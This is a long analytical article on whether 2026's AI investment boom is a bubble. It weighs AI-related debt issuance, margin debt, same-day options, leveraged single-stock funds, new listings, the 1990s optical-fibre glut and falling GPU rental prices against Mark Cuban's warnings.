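Lenders became more cautious in September. The investment bank Morgan Stanley counted $113 billion of new AI debt worldwide in June but only $23 billion in September. American companies sold no investment-grade AI bonds in the US market that month, according to *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. In October Axios published *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking*, and CoreWeave's shares lost almost 25% in a week.

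Morgan Stanley called the drop a pause. It argued that the hyperscalers had borrowed early in the year, that local opposition and power shortages had delayed projects, and that rising interest rates had forced some builders to renegotiate. Borrowers raised $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, which supports this view. But Morgan Stanley earns fees from arranging bond sales, so it has some incentive to be optimistic.

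In September, companies with low ratings or high debt raised about $14 billion of the $23 billion, and SoftBank alone sold around $10 billion of junk bonds. These figures do not show that lenders had simply shut out weak borrowers. The strong companies mostly chose to stay away. However, one large deal by a famous company is weak evidence that a small neocloud could have borrowed.

The prices of existing debt are better evidence of strain, because they also reflect borrowers who did not issue new debt. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors were wary of AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies, the opposite of what we would expect if AI borrowing were crowding out other companies. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported that the Fed found little change in the premium that investment-grade companies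 in general pay over the government's rate, and a slight rise for junk-rated ones.

Borrowing picked up again afterwards. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, reported on 27 October that corporate bond sales had passed the record set during the pandemic. By late November, one estimate put AI debt issues for the year at $599 billion (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). If that estimate covers the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's, borrowers raised $133 billion in about two months, well above the September rate. The two estimates may cover different kinds of debt, though, because the Fed's count had already passed $680 billion by October.

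The recovery in total borrowing may hide continued trouble for weaker companies. Hyperscalers can sell tens of billions of dollars of bonds in a week, which would outweigh several cancelled loans to neoclouds. Parekh reported that the neocloud Nebius had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its planned data centres. Such a company has to keep borrowing for years, so a few bad months in the debt market can halt its building plans.

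### How losses would spread

The effect of a failed data centre depends on who lent to it and in what order they are repaid. A $1 billion data centre might be funded with $200 million from its owners, $200 million from a high-yield bond fund and $600 million from a bank. If its tenant fails and the data centre sells for $700 million, the bank, which is repaid first, gets all its money back, the fund loses half of its investment and the owners lose everything. The bank loses money only if the sale price is below $600 million.

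The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold the riskier parts of data centre debt. According to 第一财经, private credit funds were still limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more than they put in. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans at low prices, but investors who need cash may sell other assets instead. Life insurers are less exposed to sudden withdrawals because many of their customers have bought pensions that they cannot easily cash in. But the largest insurers have a lot of debt relative to their capital, so a given percentage loss on their assets would wipe out a larger share of that capital.

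Losses can also reach banks, because private credit funds borrow from them to make loans. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, identified about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit in May 2026, including amounts not yet drawn. Shaping Tomorrow reports that commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. If investors withdraw money while borrowers default, a fund may draw on its credit line, and the bank has to lend more to a fund in trouble.

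The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That includes lending to large technology companies and electricity utilities, which are unlikely to default. For example, if borrowers defaulted on 10% of the total and the banks recovered 60% of that, the banks would lose about $40 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, the banks stayed above their minimum capital after hypothetical losses of about $550 billion. A failure of the AI lenders alone would therefore be unlikely to bring down the large banks. The main danger is that it would happen together with a recession and a fall in share prices.

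Central banks mostly agree with this assessment. The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses, because debt still pays for a limited part of the boom. He was more worried about hedge funds, whose borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, so a sharp fall in prices could force them to sell. He also warned that disappointing returns on AI could slow the economy as companies invest less and households spend less.

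Officials worry more about how little of this debt they can see. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that long-term debt and complex arrangements outside company accounts are paying for a rising share of AI construction. The International Monetary Fund has also pointed to circular financing among AI companies. Barr said the lack of information could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who cannot tell which insurer or fund holds the bad loans may pull money out of all of them.

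None of these institutions has published a probability of a crisis. When the New York Fed surveyed 23 market participants in September and October, 87% named AI as one of the main possible shocks to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. That measures how many people are worried, not how likely or large they think the shock would be. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt and other commitments. Like the Fed's $3 trillion, this is a maximum, not an expected loss. The Bank is also running an exercise to test how private credit and other private markets would respond to a severe shock, and plans to publish the full results in the second quarter of 2027.

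## Whether trading in AI shares is speculative

Companies are borrowing to build data centres, and many people who buy AI shares also use borrowed money, or funds and contracts that magnify each day's gains and losses. According to IBTimes UK's paraphrase, speculative trading was one of Cuban's reasons for concern. It is also one of the two parts of the strict definition of a bubble.

Exchanges don't record why people buy shares, so analysts infer motives from behaviour. Someone who buys Nvidia with savings and keeps it for ten years probably cares about its profits, while someone who buys it with a loan and sells it three hours later does not, because the company's earnings barely change in that time. Many cases are less clear. A person may hold a share for ten years only because its price keeps rising, and a fund that trades every hour may be reducing a pension scheme's risk. The most useful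 evidence is therefore how much people use products that make little sense as long-term investments, and whether that use is growing faster than the market.

### Margin debt

Margin debt is money that investors borrow from brokers to buy securities. In the United States, a buyer can usually borrow up to half the price of a share. Suppose an investor buys $10,000 of shares with $5,000 of savings and a $5,000 loan. The rules require the investor's own stake to be at least 25% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by a third, to $6,667, the stake falls to $1,667, which is 25%. If they fall any further, the investor must add cash or the broker will sell the shares, which pushes the price down for other shareholders.

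FINRA, which regulates American brokers, publishes customers' total margin debt at the end of each month in its *Margin Statistics*. The total was $1.48 trillion in September 2026, slightly below June's record of $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026). Alex Mark's *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (2026) gave $1.448 trillion for October. The total was close to $300 billion at the dot-com peak in March 2000.

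This roughly fivefold increase means little by itself, because American shares are also worth far more than in 2000. Wealth in America, a statistics website, calculated that margin debt was 1.13% of the value of American shares at the end of 2025. Given how much borrowing and share prices have risen since, the ratio was probably just under 1.2% in October 2026. In March 2000, when American shares were worth roughly $20 trillion, the ratio was about 1.5%.

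Dividing investors' borrowing by GDP gives the opposite result, 3.89% in 2025 compared with about 3% in 2000. But that ratio rises whenever shares become more valuable relative to the economy, even if investors borrow no more against each dollar of shares. Dividing by the market value of shares is better, though it can hide a rise in borrowing, because the ratio stays the same if a bubble doubles share prices and investors double their borrowing.

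The growth of margin debt is more worrying than its level. In September, margin debt was 31.4% higher than a year earlier, while the S&P 500, even at its October record, was only about 17% above its level at the end of September 2025. Annual growth in margin debt had reached 53.7% in May. Bank of America found only three higher readings since 1998, in 2000, 2007 and 2021, and share prices fell after each of them.

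Low borrowing the year before explains little of May's figure. Margin debt fell from $937 billion in January 2025 to $851 billion in April, when new American tariffs frightened investors, but in May 2026 it was still about 51% above the January 2025 level. The historical pattern is weaker evidence, because it rests on only three cases.

The figures also cover hedge funds as well as small investors, and do not show how much of the money went into AI shares. FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange collected them separately before February 2010, as Advisor Perspectives notes, so comparisons with 2000 are approximate. In a separate Federal Reserve series, FRED's *Security Brokers and Dealers; Receivables Due from Customers*, customers owed brokers $610 billion at the end of 2025, half of FINRA's total. Comparisons between dates therefore need to use the same series.

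### Options that expire the same day

An option gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price (a call) or to sell it at a fixed price (a put) by a set date. Some options expire on the day they are traded. Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 7,500 and a trader pays $500 for a same-day call at 7,550. A standard contract pays $100 for each point the index closes above 7,550. If the index closes at 7,600, a rise of 1.3%, the trader collects $5,000. If it closes at 7,550 or lower, the trader loses the $500.

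In 2025, more than half of all trading in S&P 500 options on Cboe, the Chicago exchange that lists them, was in contracts that expired the same day. Cboe estimates that small investors did roughly half of that same-day trading. Same-day trading reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Cboe Q3 revenue jumps 18% as index options trading surges* (Jakubowski, 2026). There is no comparable figure for 1999 or 2000, because Cboe has offered contracts that expire on every weekday only since 2022.

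Some of this trading is insurance, although the numbers look like gambling. A fund that fears bad news from the Federal Reserve this afternoon can buy a put that covers only those few hours. EconoTimes' *Cboe’s November Proprietary Index-Options ADV Sets Monthly Record at 8.0 Million Contracts* (2026) reported that Cboe's own index options, including those with later expiry dates, averaged a record 8.0 million contracts a day in November. AI shares fell heavily that month, so part of the record probably reflects fear.

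Trading on 4 August is better evidence of speculation. A record of more than 4 million S&P 500 calls traded that day, while trading in puts was average, according to 金融界's *FOMO恐慌性买盘引爆标普看涨期权，市场惊现“单向订单流”* (2026). Demand for calls cooled the next day as the index slipped from its high. Scott Rubner of the trading firm Citadel Securities had written that week that earnings were replacing flows of money as the main influence on the market. Companies were then reporting profits well above forecasts.

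Trading in index options is also weak evidence about AI in particular. Options on individual shares would be better evidence, and trading in them has grown modestly. *US options volumes rise 14% as Nasdaq market share slips in Q3* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that trading in US equity options rose 14.3% in the third quarter. That is close to the rise in share prices over the past year, so it does not meet the test of outgrowing the market.

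### Funds that double the daily move

A leveraged fund aims to return a multiple, usually two or three times, of the daily move in a share or an index. Over longer periods, its return can be very different from that multiple because daily returns compound. If a share falls from $100 to $90 one day and recovers to $100 the next, its owner breaks even. But $100 in a twofold fund falls 20% to $80 on the first day, then gains 22.2%, twice the share's 11.1% recovery, and ends at about $97.80. Compounding helps the fund when the share rises steadily. Two daily gains of 10% leave the share up 21% and the fund up 44%.

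The largest Nvidia fund of this kind shows how severe the effect can be. Nvidia's shares fell 14.8% between January and 13 November 2026, while the fund fell 42.3%, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Eric Balchunas Says Dip Buyers Keep Piling Into an Nvidia Fund*. The fund was still up 1,196% since December 2022, which helps explain its popularity.

Leveraged funds of all kinds held close to $200 billion in July, according to *Leveraged ETFs Gain Momentum as Borrow Demand Builds* (Chessum, 2026). In the first half of the year, funds that multiply the gains of a single share held $40.4 billion, while those that bet against a single share held only $1 billion, according to ETF Action's *Weekly Channel Summary*. The $40.4 billion includes funds for companies such as Tesla, but one fund for Nvidia and one for the memory maker Micron took in a combined $685 million in a single week. No single-share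 leveraged funds existed in 1999, and the first American ones opened in July 2022.

People also trade leveraged funds very quickly. *Record Trading Day Reflects Growth of Leveraged ETFs in the Market* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 9 June investors traded a record $90 billion of leveraged funds and funds that gain when prices fall, about half of those funds' total assets. At that pace the average holding would last two days. Not all of this trading is a bet on rising prices, since Chessum notes that traders also borrow leveraged funds and sell them, either to bet on a fall or to protect shares they want to keep. Even so, these funds are the clearest sign of short-term speculation in AI shares, because their design makes them unsuitable for holding for years.

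#### Why the funds have to sell after a fall

A fund with $100 of assets that aims to double a share's daily move needs $200 of exposure to that share, which it gets from shares and from contracts with banks. If the share falls 10%, the fund loses $20, so its exposure shrinks to $180 and its assets to $80. It now needs only $160 of exposure, so it has to sell $20 of shares. After a rise, it has to buy. Both trades push the price further in the direction it has already moved.

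Funds that bet on a fall add to the same pressure. A fund with $100 of assets that returns minus two times the daily move starts with a bet of $200 against the share. If the share drops 10%, the fund's assets grow to $120 and its bet shrinks to $180. It then needs a bet of $240, twice its new assets, so it has to sell another $60 of shares.

If every single-stock fund in the $40.4 billion aimed to double its stock's daily return, and every stock fell 10% on the same day, the funds would have to sell about $8 billion of shares before the next morning. Selling on that scale would be a lot for smaller companies' shares but manageable for those of a company as large as Nvidia.

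AMRO, an organisation in Singapore that monitors East and South-East Asian economies, cites an estimate that American leveraged funds now trade about $50 billion a day to restore their exposure, four times as much as in early 2026. This looks too high for an ordinary day. Even if the whole $200 billion were in threefold funds, a 1% market move would require only $12 billion of trading. Reaching $50 billion would require a move of about 4%.

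New money from investors can cancel the forced selling. If they put $10 into the first fund after the 10% loss, its assets rise from $80 to $90, so it needs the $180 of exposure it still has. This seems to happen often. Eric Balchunas, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote of the Nvidia fund in November that "the more it goes down the more they put in".

The most severe test of leveraged funds so far has been in South Korea. On 27 May 2026, 14 leveraged funds for the memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix began trading, along with two that bet against the companies' shares. On peak days these 16 funds accounted for around 40% of all trading on the main Korean market, although their assets were less than 1% of the two companies' value. In July regulators stopped new listings of such funds, banned their marketing and raised the minimum deposit for traders.

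AMRO says the evidence is mixed on whether such funds make markets more volatile. It thinks funds tied to one company can add to swings in that company's shares, and in the wider market if the company is large enough. Korean share prices were already unusually volatile when the funds were introduced, so the funds cannot explain all the volatility that followed.

### New listings compared with 1999

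The 1999 market would have failed Cuban's test about worthless companies going public. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who keeps the standard records, counts 476 companies that went public in the United States that year. They raised about $65 billion, and their shares rose 71% on average on the first day. Only 14% of the technology companies among them were profitable.

Goldman Sachs forecast $225 billion of listings for 2026, more than three times the 1999 total in dollars but a smaller share of the whole market's value (about 0.2%, compared with about 0.3% in 1999). A few very big companies are raising most of the money, rather than hundreds of small ones. The number of newly listed companies, their profits and their first-day gains won't be final until the year is over.

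SpaceX, a rocket company that also has an AI division, went public in June. In October Bank of America raised its price target for the shares from $235 to $275, though such targets are only opinions. Anthropic filed an amended prospectus in November, a step towards listing its shares, and OpenAI remains private. Shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which is already listed, rose 17.3% on 1 December after it announced a partnership with Nvidia, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

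None of these companies is a "skin" on another company's model, since they make their own rockets, models or chips. SpaceX's later fall below its offer price does not show that its shares were fairly priced, because an offer price that is too high leaves no room for a first-day jump. First-day gains were a good measure of public excitement in 1999, when many companies sold their shares cheaply and the public then bid them up. They are a less reliable measure when the seller has already set the price high.

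### What small investors are doing

Cuban thought in July that the public was not caught up in the AI boom. The flow of money into leveraged funds suggests that a sizeable minority of traders were. But small investors have not simply chased rising prices. During the tariff sell-off of 2025, when markets fell nearly 19%, they mostly resisted selling, according to InvestmentNews' *Leveraged ETFs ride retail trading boom*. In November 2026 they again bought as Nvidia fell.

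A sensible long-term investor might buy after a fall because the same future earnings now cost less. Others may buy out of habit, having learned it in a market that has always bounced back. The product a person chooses helps to show which is happening. Someone who buys the Nvidia fund is betting on a quick rebound, because a patient investor who believes Nvidia is cheap can buy the share itself and avoid the fund's yearly charge of 1.64% and the losses from its daily adjustments.

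The habit may not survive a long decline. InvestmentNews describes how small investors grew tired in 2022 and gradually bet on further falls. Individual investors were more pessimistic than at any time since the 2008 financial crisis. Share prices reached their low in October, but flows into leveraged funds didn't clearly favor bets on rising prices until about a month later. If that happened again, the new money that has offset the funds' forced selling would disappear just when the funds had most to sell.

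### Which measures support Cuban

| Measure | 2026 | 1999–2000 | Does it support him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of margin debt | 53.7% in the year to May, 31.4% in the year to September | Faster still in 2000 | Yes, though it covers all securities |
| Margin debt as a share of the market's value | Just under 1.2% | About 1.5% | Only partly |
| Same-day options | Record activity in the third quarter | No daily expiries | Weakly, since some of it is insurance |
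| Leveraged funds for single shares | $40.4 billion | None | Yes, most clearly |
| New listings | A few very large companies | 476 companies, mostly unprofitable in technology | Mostly not |

Someone who disagrees with Cuban can accept all of these figures and still argue that they matter little. Index funds and large institutions, rather than day traders, own most of the shares in the biggest AI companies. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which run the largest index funds, together hold about a fifth of Nvidia. Doubling the $40.4 billion in leveraged single-share funds gives about $81 billion of exposure to all their companies combined, less than 2% of what Nvidia alone was worth in March.

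But ownership is a poor guide to who sets the price. An index fund that holds Nvidia for years does not affect today's price unless money enters or leaves the fund, whereas a small group that trades constantly can affect it a lot. The Korean funds accounted for about 40% of trading but less than 1% of ownership. Index funds also buy more of a company as its share of the market grows, whatever its earnings, so they do not correct a price that speculators have pushed too high.

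Heavy trading can also follow real news. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.47% and the Nasdaq 2.36% after a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Uncertainty about when a company will publish its accounts is a good reason to sell its shares.

Nvidia's swing in November is harder to explain by earnings. Hedgeweek's *Nvidia rally triggers losses of up to 92% for leveraged short funds* reported that the shares fell 39% in a month, and rose by as much as 37% on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive. At the day's high, his return had added roughly $1 trillion to the company's value. Leveraged funds were probably not the main cause of the rebound. The American fund that bets twofold against Nvidia lost 63% that day, but it held only about $100 million, so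 it would have had to buy less than $200 million of exposure to the shares.

A change of that size in one day suggests that Nvidia's share price was far from a sober estimate of future profits either before Huang's return or after it. If the price was wrong before, the shares had been too cheap. Speculative trading can move a price too far in either direction, so speculation alone does not show that AI shares are overpriced.

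## Whether the data centres will be needed

Nvidia's share price can swing by more than a third in a month, but over ten years it depends on whether data centre owners find paying work for its chips. Cuban thinks many won't. In July he said that many data centres would become pickleball courts, and IBTimes UK reported a milder version of the warning in October.

Cuban expects use to grow about as fast as the hyperscalers predict, but he thinks the computing and electricity needed for each use will fall faster, so data centres that companies planned to fill for decades will stand idle. The weakness in his argument is that greater efficiency also makes AI cheaper, which leads people to use it more.

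### When efficiency leaves computers idle

The price elasticity of demand, written here as e, measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. A 1% price cut raises use by about 0.5% if e is 0.5, and by about 2% if e is 2.

Suppose competition makes the price of each use fall in step with the compute it needs, and e stays constant. Use then changes in proportion to (compute per use)^(−e). Total compute is use multiplied by compute per use, so it changes in proportion to:

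(compute per use)^(1 − e)

A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts compute per use to 0.1 of its old level, with these results:

| Elasticity (e) | Use of AI | Total compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2 times | Falls by 68% |
| 1 | Rises 10 times | Does not change |
| 1.5 | Rises 32 times | Rises 3.2 times |

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons described a case like the one in the table's last row. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. If efficiency caused the whole increase, the elasticity e was about 3. It was probably lower, because demand from railways and factories would have grown even if iron had not become cheaper.

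The same is true of AI, which gains users because its models get better as well as cheaper. With e at 0.5, a tenfold efficiency gain alone would cut total compute to 0.316 of its previous level. If better models also tripled use, total compute would fall by only 5% (3 × 0.316 = 0.95).

Cuban can also be right if the total compute needed rises. Suppose capacity triples while efficiency improves tenfold, and e is 1.2. The compute needed rises by only 58%, so nearly half of the new capacity is idle. Some of Cuban's critics cite Jevons to show that e is above 1, but they would also have to show that the need for compute will grow as fast as the supply.

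The formula also leaves out the computing that developers use to build new models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with only about $2 billion going to serving users and most of the rest to research and training. A developer in a race with rivals may use greater efficiency to train a better model with the same chips. But if the race ended with only a few winners, as Cuban thinks it might, much of the demand for computing to build models could disappear even if the public used AI more than ever.

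### What happened to optical fibre

Cuban compares the data centres with the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s. By a common estimate, they laid more than 80 million miles of it in the United States in the five years after Congress deregulated the industry in 1996. They relied partly on a false claim by executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in 1998.

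Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. They found that traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but had since been roughly doubling every year. Over four years, doubling every year multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000.

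More efficient equipment made the mistake worse. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many colours of light down one strand of glass, each carrying its own stream of data. In 1996 a leading system sent 16 colours at 2.5 gigabits a second each, or 40 gigabits a second in all. By 2001 the best systems sent 160 colours at 10 gigabits a second each, 40 times as much in total. Traffic that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, so better equipment on the existing strands could have carried nearly all of the growth without new fibre.

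In 2001, an estimated 5% or so of fibre, or less, was in use, and a widely repeated figure for 2005 is that about 85% was still unused. These figures slightly overstate the overbuilding, because digging the trench is the expensive part and a sensible company therefore lays far more strands than it needs at first.

The fibre was eventually used, but mostly after its first owners had lost their money. In 2004 the Indian telecoms company VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for Tyco's undersea network, which had cost more than $2 billion. Google began buying unused fibre around the same time. Cheap capacity helped make online video possible. Cuban's analogy therefore fits his view that AI can succeed while the people who pay for its infrastructure do badly.

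#### Where data centres differ

Optical fibre lasts for decades. A strand that nobody needed in 2001 could carry films in 2015, once its owner had put new equipment at each end. An AI chip loses much of its value within a few years, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so its owner cannot wait years for demand to recover. But a glut of chips should also end sooner than a glut of fibre, because if companies stop buying, the surplus shrinks as old chips wear out or become too costly to run.

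The building and its power connection are more like fibre. They last for decades, and the owner can raise their capacity by replacing the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year. At that rate, a site with a fixed power supply can do more than five times as much computing after five years (1.4⁵ = 5.4). Demand for computing has to grow just as fast to keep the same buildings full. This is the strongest version of Cuban's argument, since it doesn't depend on a breakthrough in the models.

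Unlike today's data centres, most of the fibre was unused from the day the companies laid it. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.6% of data centre capacity in the main North American markets was vacant in the first half of 2025. That figure covers data centres of every kind, and a tenant can rent space without filling it, but it is far below the 85% for fibre.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

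AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. In 2025 Epoch AI measured the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on a test. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold.

Customers' bills fall much less because customers tend to move to better models. On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November 2026, interim chief executive Colette Kress said token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). That rate would cut prices about sixfold in a year. Readers can follow prices in Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily average across many models.

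Prices are only a rough guide to efficiency. A developer may cut its price because its model needs less computing or is worth selling at a loss to win customers. In a 2024 study of language models, Epoch AI's researchers tried to measure efficiency directly. They estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of almost threefold a year. Cuban's premise about efficiency is therefore well supported.

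#### Estimates of the elasticity

Kress argued that lower prices had increased the demand for computing. She cited OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its weekly token count was 35 times higher than a year earlier and 3.5 times higher than three months earlier.

As a crude estimate, the 3.5-fold rise in use would imply an elasticity, e, of about 1.4 even if the whole 60% price cut had come in those three months. But this estimate attributes all the new use to the price cut, including use by customers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere or who came because the models had improved.

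Researchers have made more careful estimates. The economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng put the short-run elasticity just above 1 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). The same year, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz compared models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of less than 0.1.

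Cuban's argument depends on how total use responds when all AI gets cheaper, which neither number measures. When one model cuts its price, some of its new customers come from competing models, so an estimate based on such changes is probably too high for the whole market. The estimate from comparing models is probably too low, because the expensive models are usually better, which hides the effect of price. Both estimates also miss slow responses, such as a company that takes two years to redesign its customer service around cheap AI. The evidence fits any of the three cases in the table.

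### Nvidia's sales after DeepSeek

Investors have already panicked once about AI becoming more efficient. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

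The $5.6 million figure left out research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips, so it was easy to misread. DeepSeek's methods were still a real advance, and other developers could copy them because DeepSeek had published them. If greater efficiency quickly reduced the need for chips, Nvidia's sales should have suffered.

Nvidia's data centre revenue instead tripled, from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the sell-off to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which was up 110% on a year earlier, as Nvidia reported. Sales alone could reflect overordering, or customers spending money that Nvidia had provided, but existing chips were also in heavy use. In November 2025, ten months after the sell-off, Nvidia's management said that "the clouds are sold out" and that even Ampere chips, a 2020 design, were fully in use, according to VectorShift.

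This episode shows that one large gain in efficiency need not cause a glut. It does not show that DeepSeek increased demand, since the hyperscalers were already planning huge data centres and nobody knows how many chips they would have bought without DeepSeek. It also covers less than two years, whereas Cuban is talking about buildings that companies mean to use for decades.

### Chip rents in late 2026

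The hourly rental price of an AI chip is a more direct test than the elasticity. It tends to rise when demand for computing outgrows supply and fall when chips sit idle, whatever the reason.

For most of 2026, chip rents were evidence against Cuban's claim. Kress said that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, a design from 2022, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a newer chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Nvidia has an interest in reporting high rents, but independent data broadly support its account. According to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), the price tracker Ornn put the rent for the B200, another Blackwell chip, at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. At such rents, a cloud company could recover the cost of a chip in about nine months.

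But rents had begun to fall by then. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gave Ornn's figures for late November. The B200's rent was 8.8% below its peak earlier that month, and that of the H200, a Hopper chip, was 16% below. The B300's rent was 24% below its mid-October peak.

SpaceX, which rents out computing, had also cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were scarce, and the cut brought their price down to what large customers pay.

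Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that prices were falling only for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he said some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. This is plausible because training a leading model requires many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, and small groups in different buildings are a poor substitute. There can therefore be a glut of small groups and a shortage of large clusters at the same time.

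#### Long leases

Rents on multi-year contracts fell further. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), it found that these rents had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, wrote that if the report was true, the fall had only begun. One buyer, Eugene Cheah of the start-up Featherless AI, reported a smaller discount, having found leases of three to five years at 20% below October's average.

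Rents on long leases are useful because they reflect what renters expect future prices to be. Nobody would sign a five-year lease at today's hourly price if they expected that price to halve next year. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared contracts of different lengths in October, before the recent drop. The prices are per megawatt of electricity that a site can supply to its machines.

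| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40m | CoreWeave |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22m–$50m, estimated by the bank HSBC | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google |
| Three years | Over $20m | The neocloud IREN |
| Five years | $9.7m–$18.7m | IREN with Microsoft and with Nvidia, and Nscale's average |

If the short-term price is $40 million now and falls by 40% a year, it will average about $18 million over five years, close to the top of the range for five-year contracts. This would suggest that the market expected rents for today's chips to fall steeply even while computing was scarce. But the expected fall may be smaller, because owners accept a lower price for certainty and companies signed these contracts at different times. Lower rents would not necessarily mean that chips sit idle, because an old chip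 earns less as soon as a better one is available.

The November drop has similarly mixed causes. According to 财联社, a new American export order left a temporary surplus of chips in the United States, while higher borrowing costs and construction delays reduced how many chips AI companies could take. None of these is the efficiency that Cuban has in mind. If the export order explains most of the fall, rents should recover as American customers absorb the surplus. If rents keep falling through 2027 while new chips arrive, his case will be much stronger.

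#### Tenants who leave or rent too much

Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX show how hard it is to interpret a single contract. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, June 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had been unable to connect one of its data centres properly to the others, partly because their chips did not match. SpaceX rented that data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. So in mid-2026, even a data centre that had disappointed its owner could attract a rich tenant.

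By November the arrangement looked less secure. Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, but could cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Both sides spoke about the deal's future with a negotiation in mind. Anthropic's executives told analysts that it would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk responded that Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted far more capacity.

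SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. SpaceX was already offering them to others for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent of $6.53. Anthropic may need less computing or may prefer newer chips. The discount is better evidence about demand than Anthropic's decision, because it suggests that SpaceX expects H200 rents to keep falling.

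Some smaller companies have rented more GPU power than they can use. Brokers described a growing resale market in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. According to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), one seller is a well-known start-up that earns tens of millions of dollars a month. Such companies signed long leases when chips were scarce, and they still owe rent when they pause between training runs.

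A claim that data centres are full doesn't show that all their chips are in use, because a cloud company counts a chip as sold when a customer pays for it, even if the chip does nothing all night. During a shortage, customers hold on to spare chips, which makes demand look higher than it is. This hoarding can reverse quickly, because customers give up their spare chips once they trust that they can rent more when they need them.

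Published rents can also mislead, because some are deal prices and others are advertised prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October one index of completed deals put the H100, the most common Hopper chip, at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Comparing the advertised price in one month with the deal price in the next would show a 22% fall even if neither price had changed.

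### Video and agents

Cuban says video could prove him wrong. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* measured the electricity that freely available models used. A five-second video took about 3.4 million joules, roughly 500 times as much as a text answer from a large model. If one in a hundred text requests became a request for a short video, the electricity used to answer all the requests would rise about sixfold. Video models will become more efficient, but people may then ask for longer and sharper videos.

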